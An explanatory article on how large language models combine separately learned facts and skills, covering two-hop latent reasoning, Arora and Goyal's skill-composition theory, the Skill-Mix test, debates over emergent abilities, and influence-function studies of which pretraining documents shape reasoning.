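# How language models combine learned facts and reasoning patterns, and whether that is understanding

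## What does it mean for a language model to combine what it has learned?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, in which related facts often appear far apart. For example, one page gives the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died, and an unrelated page shows the periodic table. Composition means combining separately learned facts or skills to produce an answer that none of them gives alone. Working out which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death requires composition, because neither page contains the answer. Researchers disagree about how often models really do this and whether it amounts to understanding.

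### Training, layers and the forward pass

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of its making, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that did come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

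If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody marks which sentences state facts or which arguments are valid. The model retains any facts or valid patterns of argument at this stage because doing so made the next token easier to predict.

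Those internal numbers are the parameters, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, describes them as the strengths of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the previous layer, called activations, into a more abstract representation. Parameters stay fixed after training, but the network computes new activations for every input. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces a set of probabilities for the next token. The model writes a ten-token answer in ten forward passes, adding each new token to the input for the next pass.

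In a forward pass on the words "Tesla died at the age of", a model assigns a high probability to "86". The fact exists in the model as this tendency, rather than as a stored sentence.

Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation spent on training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 102.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, and a plan to pre-train it on 20 trillion tokens within three months using 480 specialised processors. Parameters, data and computation need not grow at the same rate. In the family of models that the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers, the largest has 67 times as many parameters as the smallest (400 billion against 6 billion) but trained on only 1.7 times as many tokens (17 trillion against 10 trillion). Only some parameters are active for any one token, 13 billion in the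 largest model and 1 billion in the smallest. Training computation grows roughly with active parameters multiplied by tokens, so the largest took something like 22 times as much. "A bigger model" can therefore mean several things. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, developers have drawn more of their gains from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use.

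### Facts and reasoning patterns

An atomic fact is a single stored relation between two things. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write such a fact as a triplet and treat the relation as a function, so that r(e) is whatever stands in relation r to the entity e. The Tesla question, which comes from Greenblatt's post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reads: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" In this notation it comes apart as follows:

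- r1 is "age at death", and r1(Tesla) = 86
- r2 is "element with this atomic number", and r2(86) = radon
- so r2(r1(Tesla)) = radon

This is a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two atomic facts, with the result of the first used as the input to the second. The 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate result that links the two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives an example where the bridge entity is a person: in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", it is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. The order is fixed in both cases because the second fact can't be looked up without the bridge entity, just as the 86 is needed before using the periodic table.

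Other questions require both facts and a way of reasoning. Take "Could Tesla have read about Hiroshima?" Tesla died on 7 January 1943, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. To answer the question from these dates, the model also needs the rule that dead people can't read. Applying this rule is a skill, meaning a reusable ability needed for many different texts, and a model could have learned it from obituaries and detective stories that never mention Tesla or Hiroshima. The model also has to recognize that "Hiroshima" here means the bombing, since Tesla may well have read about the city, and it has to think of comparing the dates.

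Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 questions of this sort and called them strategy questions, because the questions do not state the strategy for answering them. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" takes the same steps to answer as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", but only the second question spells them out. The paper divides the steps into retrievals, which fetch information, and operations, which apply a logical function to the retrieved information. The Hiroshima question takes two retrievals (when did Tesla die, when did the bomb fall) and one operation (did the bomb fall before he died). These retrievals do not depend on each other and could run in parallel, whereas in the radon question one lookup needs the result of the other.

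The line between facts and reasoning patterns is not perfectly sharp. The rule "the dead do not read" could also be counted as a fact. But it is more general than a fact like the date of Tesla's death, which helps only with questions about Tesla, because it applies to anyone who has died.

### Written steps and unwritten ones

A model can answer the radon question by writing out the intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. It writes that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Once "86" is in the text, every later forward pass has it as input, and the model only has to answer a one-hop question.

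In latent reasoning, the model doesn't write out its intermediate steps. It must answer "radon" at once, and the bridge entity, if it forms at all, forms only in the activations. The fixed order of the layers makes this difficult. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a model that stores the first fact in its 20th layer and the second in its 10th. By the time the forward pass has found the bridge entity, it has already passed the layer that stores the second fact. Large models still succeed some of the time. In *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), three of them correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions whose single facts they all knew. The difference between latent and written reasoning also matters for oversight, because people can read a chain of thought but cannot read activations in the same way.

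The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks from which a model's training examples came. A question whose exact wording never appeared in training can still fall well inside it. Compositional generalization is success on a problem whose parts appeared in training but whose combination did not. A problem is out of distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples, as a chain of six facts would for a model trained only on chains of two.

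An experimenter who trains a small model on purpose-built data can say exactly which combinations were absent. For a commercial model, the claim that it never saw a combination is usually a rough estimate, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, it is difficult to search a whole pre-training corpus for documents that already contain the answer.

### Three routes to the same answer

A model that replies "radon" with no steps shown may have memorized the answer, because the question and answer appeared together in its training data. That was always likely for "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". It was once very unlikely for the Tesla question, but it is less unlikely now because the question is on the web. Greenblatt asked readers not to repost the dataset for this reason.

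A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the intended steps, and it can work even if no text ever stated the answer. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on chains that run from a product to its maker to the maker's headquarters. One example is the Toyota Alphard, a car made by Toyota, which is based in the city of Toyota. A model could answer correctly by copying the first word of the question. Another chain runs from the monument Taq-i Kisra to Iraq to Baghdad. The ruin stands near Baghdad, so texts about it are likely to mention the city, and a model could get the answer from a loose association between the two names, without the step through Iraq. "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" seems to require two steps, identifying the president and then recalling his birthday. But Greenblatt notes that writers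 so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president that the phrase works almost as his name, so the question requires only the second step.

The model may instead have combined two facts: Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Its answer would then depend on both, so if it had learned that Tesla died at 79, it would have answered "gold", whereas a stored answer would still be "radon". Yang and colleagues argue that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, correcting the basic facts will never be enough, because the complex facts won't change with them. Detkov and colleagues give an everyday example of a model that has learned whom a person married and then learns that this person has become president, but still cannot name the president's spouse.

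All three routes produce the word "radon", so you cannot tell from a correct reply which one the model used. Training does not separate them either because, as Balesni and colleagues observe, the loss depends on whether the predicted answer was right and not on how the model reached it. A network may even change routes as it learns. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tracked a model through training and found that, early on, the final answer already had a substantial probability while the bridge entity had not clearly formed. The bridge entity emerged before the answer only later in training. On a question the model had memorized, its replies could look identical at both stages.

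A model must know two facts before it can combine them, but knowing both does not guarantee that it can. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend if the person had been absent from their two-hop training.

The three routes can also overlap. Yang and colleagues expected a single prediction to draw on several internal pathways at once, from crude word association to real multi-step inference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, note that a model might encode the combined relation as a single relation, much as English speakers can use the word "grandmother" without working out "the mother of a parent" each time. Whether to call that a stored answer or an abstraction is partly a matter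 of taste.

Researchers can choose questions on which shortcuts should fail. Balesni and colleagues invented fictional people, so that no existing text could have joined the facts about them. Detkov and colleagues excluded every chain in which two non-neighbouring items had a direct link in Wikidata, a public database of facts, or in which one item's name appeared inside an earlier one's, as "Toyota" does in "Toyota Alphard". Greenblatt picked question types with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5 per cent. None of these filters fully rules out shortcuts for facts about the real world. Two things with no link in Wikidata may still have been mentioned together on a web page.

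People usually claim that a model understands because it gives correct answers, so it matters how the model produced them. A stored answer is evidence that somebody else once worked the problem out. A model that relies on a shortcut will fail once the helpful cue is gone, whereas a model that combines facts should also handle new pairs of facts that nobody has put together. Where an experiment establishes this ability, some researchers regard it as a form of understanding, or at least as good evidence of one. Others regard it as pattern matching with smaller pieces, in which the model answers from similarity to fragments seen in training, and they think understanding requires something else. Khandelwal and Pavlick connect this disagreement to a much older debate about whether behaviour that looks compositional, in any mind, has to come from a compositional process.

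## Why would a larger model manage combinations it never saw?

No collection of text contains every combination of the skills that a model could learn from it. Ten thousand skills can form hundreds of trillions of combinations of four, and people have written examples of very few. Larger models still tend to do better than smaller ones on tasks that need several skills, even though developers pre-train both simply to predict the next token. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, gave a mathematical argument for why this should happen. They started from the measured rate at which prediction improves with scale, added some assumptions about how texts draw on skills, and derived how quickly success on combinations has to improve, without looking inside a network.

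### Excess loss

Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers have choices. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable. Arora and Goyal therefore split a model's average loss into an unavoidable part, which comes from these choices, and an excess part, which comes from the model's shortcomings. They use a scaling law, a formula that other researchers fitted to a family of models called Chinchilla:

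average loss = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part, and the other two terms are the excess. By this formula a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.11, of which 0.50 is excess. With ten times as many of both, the loss is about 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. The total has fallen by only 12 per cent, but the excess has halved. (Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens means about a hundred times the training computation, so this is an expensive step.)

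The excess matters because misunderstandings show up in it. Arora and Goyal use a classic example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Human readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen. If a model gives each reading a probability of one half, its loss on who feared violence is log 2, or about 0.69, all of which is excess.

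Ordinary text doesn't come with such questions, so Arora and Goyal imagine a process that adds multiple-choice questions to it at test time. They assume that a model's average loss on these questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary prediction. They prove only a weaker claim, that wherever the excess loss is small, there is some two-way question the model will rarely get wrong. The question used in the proof is an odd one (does the next word belong to this list or to that one?). The assumption about loss is plausible for sensible questions, but it can fail when the text changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

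### The skill graph

The theory models language as a graph with skills on one side and text-pieces, each a paragraph to a few pages long, on the other. A line joins a skill to a text-piece if a reader needs that skill to answer the questions about the text. Winograd's sentence needs pronoun resolution, a grasp of "because", and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Other sentences with a tricky pronoun may be about surgery or football and need different knowledge. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that every text-piece needs k skills, chosen at random.

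A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions in text-pieces that need that skill. Its competence on a pair or larger set of skills is its success rate on the questions in text-pieces that need all of them, so this definition doesn't require saying what it means to "combine" skills.

Suppose a model makes a mistake on a tenth of all text-pieces. Its average loss is the same whether the mistakes are spread evenly across skills or all fall on the pieces that need irony. Nobody knows which text-pieces a trained model will get wrong, so Arora and Goyal allow for the worst case. Their Theorem 8 shows that even then the mistakes can't be concentrated in many skills at once, because every text-piece that needs irony also needs k − 1 other skills picked at random, and a mistake on it also counts as a mistake on those skills.

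More exactly, let θ be the fraction of text-pieces with mistakes. Whichever pieces these are, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have mistakes on no more than a fraction βθ of their own text-pieces, for any α and β (with β above 1 and αβ below 1) that satisfy

H(θ) + kθ [ H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α)) ] < 0

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). The first term grows with the number of ways to choose which text-pieces go wrong. The bracket is negative, and it measures how unlikely a random graph is to join any one such choice heavily to the same group of skills. If the sum is below zero, the unlikelihood wins and almost certainly no such choice exists.

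If a model makes mistakes on a tenth of text-pieces and each piece uses 8 skills, the formula guarantees that, for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most 31 per cent of the pieces that use the skill. With 16 skills per piece, that limit falls to 24 per cent. Arora and Goyal infer that complex writing should teach skills more efficiently than simple writing, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

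### From single skills to pairs and fours

Corollary 13, the result about combinations, follows from this. If a smaller model has a loss of d and a larger one has a loss of d/k', the larger model has the same guarantee on sets of k' skills (k'-tuples) as the smaller one has on single skills.

The proof for pairs joins text-pieces two at a time. Each double piece needs 2k random skills, or k random pairs. It counts as wrong if either half contains a mistake, so double pieces go wrong up to twice as often as single ones. But the larger model makes half as many mistakes, so its double pieces go wrong no more often than the smaller model's single pieces. The same theorem then applies, with "pair" in place of "skill".

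If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, one such increase brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before. A second increase brings sets of four to that level, and a third brings sets of eight. In the example above, the first increase cuts the share of text-pieces with mistakes from 10 per cent to 5. The 31 per cent limit that applied to single skills then applies to pairs, and the limit for single skills drops to about 16 per cent.

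These are lower bounds, and real models could do better. The accounting is deliberately harsh. If a model misses a question because it is weak at one skill, the mistake counts against every skill the text-piece needs. Arora and Goyal also describe the improvement as "slow emergence", and the corollary doesn't imply that pairs suddenly become possible at a particular size.

### Counting the combinations

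A model that is competent on many sets of four skills probably never saw most of them in training, so exposure alone would not explain its competence. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, which make about 4.2 × 10^14 different sets of four. A text-piece with 8 skills contains 70 such sets, so 10 billion text-pieces contain at most 7 × 10^11, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. If a model were competent on even a tenth of all sets of four, at least 98 per cent of those would be new to it.

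The argument works only for sets of at least this size. The same skills make only 50 million pairs, so in the same pieces of text each pair would appear more than 5,000 times on average, and each set of three about three times. In this example, then, a model's success on pairs is no evidence that it can go beyond its training data.

The argument also assumes that skills are drawn uniformly. Suppose 100 common skills account for 90 per cent of the skills that texts call for. Then about two thirds of the sets of four skills that a model meets consist only of common ones. There are fewer than 4 million such sets, and the training text would contain each of them many thousands of times. A model could then succeed on two thirds of what it meets without handling any new combinations. Arora and Goyal extend their theorem to skewed frequencies, but the guarantee then covers a share of skills weighted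 by how often they occur, which may leave out the rare ones. They also expect models to learn combinations of frequent skills first.

People who build training data also have reason not to treat all combinations as equal. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on choosing skill combinations, selects each new skill based on how much it adds to those already chosen, because related skills overlap.

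### What the theory leaves unexplained

The scaling law describes loss on text that the model did not train on. If texts mix skills at random, most of this text contains new combinations of skills, and under the law, larger models predict it better. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that networks can handle new combinations, and work out what this implies for particular skills and sets of skills. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why training produces such networks, and use the scaling law in place of an explanation that no one has.

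The guarantee also covers only text of the same kind as the training text, so it doesn't apply if the mix of skills or the style of the questions changes. Even on familiar text, a model may never become competent at some skills and combinations.

Treating combinations as random sets of skills is another simplification, since the arrangement of the skills can matter as much as their number. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned solutions that split the work evenly between two halves before they learned long lopsided ones. Even among solutions of the same depth, some shapes stayed fragile. A theory that treats a combination as an unordered set cannot explain this difference.

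The prediction can also depend on how combining is defined. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use a similar graph, but they assume that a model can combine skills A and C once it has seen A with B and B with C often enough. As the training data grow, small clusters of linked skills abruptly join into one giant cluster. Their theory therefore predicts that the ability to combine most pairs appears at a threshold, with plateaus before and after. Both theories are consistent with larger models combining more skills, so that finding alone can't show which is right.

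### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, turned the counting argument into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, including metaphor, red herring (bringing in something irrelevant to distract from a question) and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). They also chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. For each trial they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all the skills. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example, and the model had a chance to revise its answer. To stop developers training for the test, they published only ten skills and ten topics.

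In one test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had to write three sentences about duelling that combined four skills: a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is mostly true to a particular case) and some everyday physics. It wrote as a duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and his victory as certain as an object's fall. He says he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and that he could lose only because of uneven ground. GPT-4 wrote four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when asked to check. When Yu and colleagues tried some four-skill prompts themselves, each took them over seven minutes.

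A text earns one point for each of the k skills and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, so full marks are k + 3. Each model wrote three texts per combination, a grading model marked each text three times, and the best of the three texts counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations that got full marks with GPT-4 as the grader. The strict version gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name, and leaves out combinations with any of the 17 most common skills.

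| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, strict version | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

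Meta trained the LLaMA-2 models on the same data, so they give the fairest comparison of sizes. On pairs, the larger ones did better, as the theory would suggest. Across model families, size predicted performance poorly. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Xwin, with 70 billion. In the test, models write text, whereas the theory is about answering questions on what they read, so the results support the theory only indirectly.

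Yu and colleagues used GPT-4's scores at k = 5 and k = 6 against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that stitch together what they have read. (Whether a parrot in the philosophical sense could pass such a test is a separate matter.) Yu and colleagues gave the charge a narrow meaning that they could test: a model goes beyond parroting if it correctly uses combinations of skills and topic that were absent from its training text. They estimated three quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. After removing the commonest skills, an average skill appears in at most 1.44 per cent of short passages and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent, and there are at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a given combination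 is at most

0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

The formula gives about 0.07 passages per combination for k = 5 and 0.001 for k = 6. So at most 7 per cent of five-skill combinations were already in the text, while GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 per cent. More than a third of its successes must therefore have been new. With six skills, nearly all of them were. The argument doesn't work for k = 4, because the formula gives almost five passages per combination, enough for every combination to have already been in the text.

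The five-skill result is fragile. GPT-4's training data are secret, and if the corpus were twice as large as assumed, the 7 per cent would rise above 12. Yu and colleagues also tested only pairs of skills for independence, and the real figure would be higher if skills tend to occur together. The six-skill margin is much wider, so that result could hold despite considerable error of both kinds. But both results rest on few texts. If the strict version reused the original 100 combinations, as its description suggests, removing the common skills left about 40 at k = 5 and about 30 at k = 6. The 12 per cent would then be roughly five texts, and the 8 per cent two or three.

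Skill-Mix success rates also depend heavily on the grader. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model scored 90 per cent on pairs of skills when LLaMA-2 graded it, but 28 per cent when GPT-4 did. Yu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 was biased towards models in its own family, and that the GPT family had a smaller bias towards its own models. Human graders also varied. Five researchers marked five of GPT-4's texts and differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average. Comparisons under one grader are therefore safer than the absolute numbers.

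### Learning to combine from examples

A small model can also learn to combine skills from examples, although the theory ties this ability to scale. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write Skill-Mix texts with one, two or three skills and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned two small models on these texts, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specialized set. The examples with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which include logic, everyday physics and reasoning about other minds, appeared only in the single-skill examples.

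Before fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model earned full marks on 4 per cent of combinations of three held-back skills, and afterwards on 37 per cent. Its rate on combinations of four held-back skills rose from 1 to 9 per cent, although no training text had combined more than three skills. The rates for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 8 to 49 per cent on three skills and from 1 to 26 per cent on four.

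Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models had only learned the individual skills better by fine-tuning them on the single-skill texts alone. LLaMA-2's success rate then rose from 46 to 87 per cent on single held-back skills, but only from 4 to 5 per cent on three at once. Mistral gained more on three, going from 8 to 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the examples of combined skills taught a "meta-skill" of combining. Arora and Goyal's theory does not predict this, because it covers only as many skills at once as the training texts contain.

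GPT-4 both wrote the examples and marked the results, so it might have given higher marks to texts that resembled its own. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, mark the answers again. Its scores were higher throughout (57 per cent instead of 33 on three skills drawn from the whole list), but they still showed a gain from fine-tuning. The improvement therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

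However, the two models' scores on held-back skills were too low to show that they were producing new combinations. Zhao and colleagues estimate an 11 per cent chance that a given five-skill combination already appears in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. With some four-skill texts added to the training, the models scored only 5 and 2 per cent on combinations of five held-back skills, compared with 16 and 23 per cent on five of the literary and rhetorical skills.

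Later work suggests that models need some examples of combining skills, and that these examples help most when the models already have the skills. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study of training after pre-training, used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results) extended the models' ability to chains of three to five parts if they had already seen two-part chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve every part. In another experiment, however, reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills without such examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on composed tasks, which improved only modestly on new tasks that called for skills they lacked, such as calculating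 in several dimensions. Zhao and colleagues' models, by contrast, had already practised each of the held-back skills on its own.

A model may also be able to learn skills separately and combine them later. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned a new token for each of two logical skills in separate training runs. It could then use both tokens in one text with high accuracy, as graded by GPT-5, though it had never trained on them together. But this was only one pair, from the ten skills that Yu and colleagues had made public, and by the counting argument, combining just two skills is weak evidence of novelty.

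### Why steady gains can look sudden

If a task has five steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the whole task succeeds with probability p^5. I.e. the probabilities multiply:

| Each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 95% |

A model that improves steadily from 50 to 90 per cent on each step goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Someone who measured only the final answer might think that a new ability had appeared. (The same arithmetic makes errors compound in long problems.)

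This product rule accounts for much of the decline in Skill-Mix. As k rose from 2 to 6, the average share of skills that GPT-4 got right fell only from 96 to 84 per cent, while the share of answers with full marks fell from 94 to 29 per cent. For k = 6, the rule gives 0.84 to the sixth power, or about 35 per cent, which is close to the observed 29. Corollary 13 uses similar arithmetic. When errors are rare, a model fails about twice as often on a pair of skills as on one, so it has to halve its error rate to be as reliable on pairs as it was on single skills.

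The rule treats skills as independent, which is only approximately true. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested lost between 4 and 10 per cent in accuracy when it had to use a skill inside a longer task that mixed several. Accuracy fell even for skills that the models had nearly mastered in isolation. A forecast that multiplies the success rates of isolated skills will therefore tend to overestimate performance on the combined task.

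Researchers have argued about how many apparent jumps the rule can explain. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. For three-digit addition, a well-known case, Berti and colleagues cite scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. But if each answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, those scores correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit, a fairly even climb for each doubling in size.

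Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument more generally in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens in each answer, rather than by whether the whole answer was right, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by their choice of measure.

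Berti and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter. Counting wrong tokens is a strange way to judge arithmetic. For 4237 + 5487, the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. A user who needs the sum needs the whole answer to be right, and on that measure the jump is real. Some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, also show jumps under measures that give partial credit. But Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analyzed thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks.

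Part of this disagreement may come from training only one network at each size. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the networks split into a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. Larger networks were steadily more likely to learn the task, but training a single network at each size could have shown a sudden jump in performance.

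A threshold can also come from the network's architecture, and then it appears whichever measure is used. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Below that number, gradual improvement in the parts doesn't help, because the network has too few layers to carry out the steps in order.

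## Where do a model's reasoning patterns come from?

Arora and Goyal's theory estimates how quickly skills improve with scale, but it doesn't identify which training texts those skills come from. Suppose a model works out (7 − 4) × 7 by writing "7 − 4 = 3" and then "3 × 7 = 21". It may be repeating these exact calculations from its training text. It may have learned a general procedure (brackets first, then multiply) from calculations with other numbers. Or it may have learned many narrow rules about numbers that together happen to make 21 the likely answer. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have looked for evidence in the training text and inside the network.

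### Tracing answers back to documents

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered would be to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. g(a) is the same list for the answer. If the two gradients point the same way, an adjustment that makes the document easier to predict also makes the answer easier to predict, and the score is high. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss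 is fairly flat, because a single document can move the parameters further in those directions. For a large model, H is far too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents from the pre-training text, totaling about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question asked for the name and height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple math problems that the models solved in written steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger solved linear equations, and both found the slope of a line through two points.

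Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent. They found it for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even counting answers whose steps appeared in separate documents. A partial search of lower-ranked documents found at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the steps weren't simply missing from the sample.

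The documents that ranked highly for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope. At least one such document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1), and another was an exam question with that formula as its answer. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, as you would expect if the model learned a method from it that works for any numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues also tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. Some of the overlap still seems to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

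Computer code was unusually influential. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as expected, and other code appeared twice as often. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely, and the study doesn't establish how the helpful code differs from the harmful code.

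The scores overlapped between questions of the same type, but generally not between different types, such as slopes and arithmetic. These results are evidence that the "procedures" models learn are methods for particular kinds of problem, which are much narrower than a general ability to reason.

### How far to trust the scores

The 2.5 billion tokens were only a sample of the pre-training text. The sample might have missed the documents that mattered most for reasoning if they were very rare, in which case the models could be copying after all. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because sums with small numbers are common. They also did not study fine-tuning, and models released since then have learned much from reinforcement learning, which a study of pre-training text can't capture.

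A more basic doubt is whether influence scores find the right documents. Ruis and colleagues checked this during fine-tuning and found that removing the highest-scoring documents lowered a model's accuracy more than removing random ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on pre-training. They trained small models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences relevant to a grammatical pattern or a fact. If only the model trained on the full collection learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have helped teach it, so they should get high scores.

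On average they did, but the rankings were inconsistent. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked examples had the right pattern. For reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), the highest figure was 30 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a keyword search. For facts, the highest figure was 35 per cent. In the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

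This weakens one of Ruis and colleagues' arguments. If influence scores often miss sentences that state a fact, an answer's absence from the top 500 is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more reliable, because the same method produced both figures. It would mislead only if the method missed worked sums more often than facts. Sindlinger and colleagues' models were also far smaller than Cohere's, and earlier research suggests that influence scores detect more abstract connections in larger models.

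Training experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose what the model reads. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on descriptions of procedures, such as the source code of a program. The models could then carry out the procedures, though less reliably than when the descriptions were in the prompt. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that began their training on abstract procedural data later did better on two tests of common sense. This is some evidence that one kind of data can help with quite different tasks, which Ruis and colleagues had left open.

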